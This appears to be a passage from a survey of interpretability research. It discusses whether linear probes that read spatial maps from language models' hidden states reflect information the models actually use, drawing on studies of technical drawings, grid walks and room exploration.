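Liang and colleagues' audit of technical drawings compared heads with the models' own answers to the same questions. A linear head classified the relation between two shapes with a macro-F1 of 0.683 to 0.725 across eight models. When the models had to complete the line with one of the eight relation names, they scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this kind of bias toward particular answers raised the scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

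The comparison favours the heads, which trained on many labelled examples while the models had none. Some of the gap may reflect the models' unfamiliarity with the labels. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 examples, the models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Heads trained on the same examples scored 0.611–0.627, and decision trees trained on the raw numbers scored at most 0.484. The models' hidden states evidently made the task easy to learn. But fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models already had the answers and only lacked a way to express them.

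Of two interventions, only the second tested whether the model uses what the head reads. In the first, the researchers corrupted one shape's input and then restored its clean hidden state partway through the network. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the head's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows how information travels to the place where the head reads it, but not whether the model uses it. In the second, they added the average difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" to the hidden states and looked at the model's answer. At most 7.0% of answers changed to "parallel", no better than with random directions. The edits had fixed lengths of up to 8, whatever the size of the hidden states, so some may have been too weak.

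### A few worked examples

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models were given a random walk over a grid in which each cell was named with a word, and their hidden states came to reflect the grid's layout. The prompt then showed pairs of words related by a fixed movement on the grid, and the models had to apply the same movement to a new word. They did poorly, even though the layout could be read from their hidden states.

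Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues repeated the task with fruit names in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). A prompt might list a walk of 48 to 80 steps such as "apple, lime, fig", followed by pairs of fruits that lie two cells apart from left to right. They then added up to 32 worked examples before the prompt, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits' positions changed in every example, so a model couldn't copy them from one to the next. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models on all five layouts tested.

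Given two fruits, the heads could tell whether their cells were neighbours about as well without worked examples as with 32. But the layout moved to different directions in the hidden state when the number of examples changed. Heads trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without any, and heads generally did worse the further the number of examples was from the number they were trained on. A researcher who used one head for every prompt could have wrongly concluded that the model had no map for some of them.

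To test whether the models used the layout, Matsutani and colleagues erased it instead of moving anything:

$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi(h - \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over all the cells, and $\Pi$ picks out the directions the head reads. After the edit, the hidden states of all cells are identical along those directions. For most layouts the head reads only two directions out of 2,560 or more, and the other directions may contain copies of the layout that later layers can use to restore it. A single erasure with no effect would therefore have been weak evidence that the model doesn't use the layout, so the researchers trained a new head on the edited states, erased what it found, and repeated this up to 20 times.

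Erasing the layout lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing the same number of random directions, and the difference grew when the prompt contained worked examples. This is good evidence that the examples made the models rely more on the layout, but that reliance doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy. Matsutani and colleagues found that the models also learned shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely candidates, and describe the models' use of the layout as partial.

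When an intervention based on a pose head fails, the failure may depend on the prompt. A model that doesn't use the walker's position after one story might use it after several solved stories, and the researcher would need to retrain the head before testing this.

### Maps that a model writes out

One could also skip the head and ask the model for its map. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three connected rooms with twelve objects, through either text descriptions or images. After each step, they asked the model to give the coordinates and facing direction of every object seen so far. They scored the final map on positions, directions between objects and facing directions.

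GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, scored 80.0% and 81.4% in the text version and 32.2% and 52.1% with images. Map quality correlated with accuracy on separate questions about the rooms, at 0.42 and 0.47 for text and 0.57 and 0.65 for images. When Zhang and colleagues put the true map in the prompt, accuracy on the questions rose to about 95%, so the models can use a written map. Supplying the map is itself a kind of intervention, and it doesn't require access to hidden states.

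The model scored slightly lower when it wrote its own map before answering. Zhang and colleagues infer that its internal map is richer than the one it writes, and call the difference an externalization gap. That is possible, but a simpler explanation requires no internal map. The model can answer a question by attending to the few observations that matter, whereas a mistake in a map it has written may lead to a wrong answer.

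The researchers also report that written maps get worse over time. From one step to the next, the written position of an object seen earlier became less accurate in about a third of checks with text and about 40% with images, although nothing had moved. They take this as a sign of unstable beliefs, but some of the instability may come from sampling. The model wrote each map afresh, with its words sampled at random (at a temperature of 1). If the errors in successive maps were independent, the later map would be worse about half the time.

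The map a model writes can be more or less accurate than the one a head predicts. The written map can be better because the model produces it over many tokens and can do dead reckoning as it writes, whereas a head reads the hidden state at one moment. It can be worse because the model has to turn positions into numerals in an unfamiliar format. The robot-gripper study found such a difficulty, although a constant guess accounted for much of the head's advantage there. Heads also learn from thousands of correct answers and may fill in whatever the hidden state lacks. A written coordinate becomes part of the text the model reads as it produces later tokens, while a head's output never returns to the model.

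The head's output can be compared with the model's own on any model whose hidden states can be inspected, and their mistakes are more useful than their scores. Suppose the head places the mill west of the gate when it is really to the east. If the model also puts the mill on the west side of its written map and directs a traveller west to reach it, the head's reading, the written map and the directions probably share a source. If the model directs the traveller east, it must have worked out the route from something the head did not read. Changing the mill's position in the written map, and separately in the hidden state, would then show which of the two the model uses to give directions.
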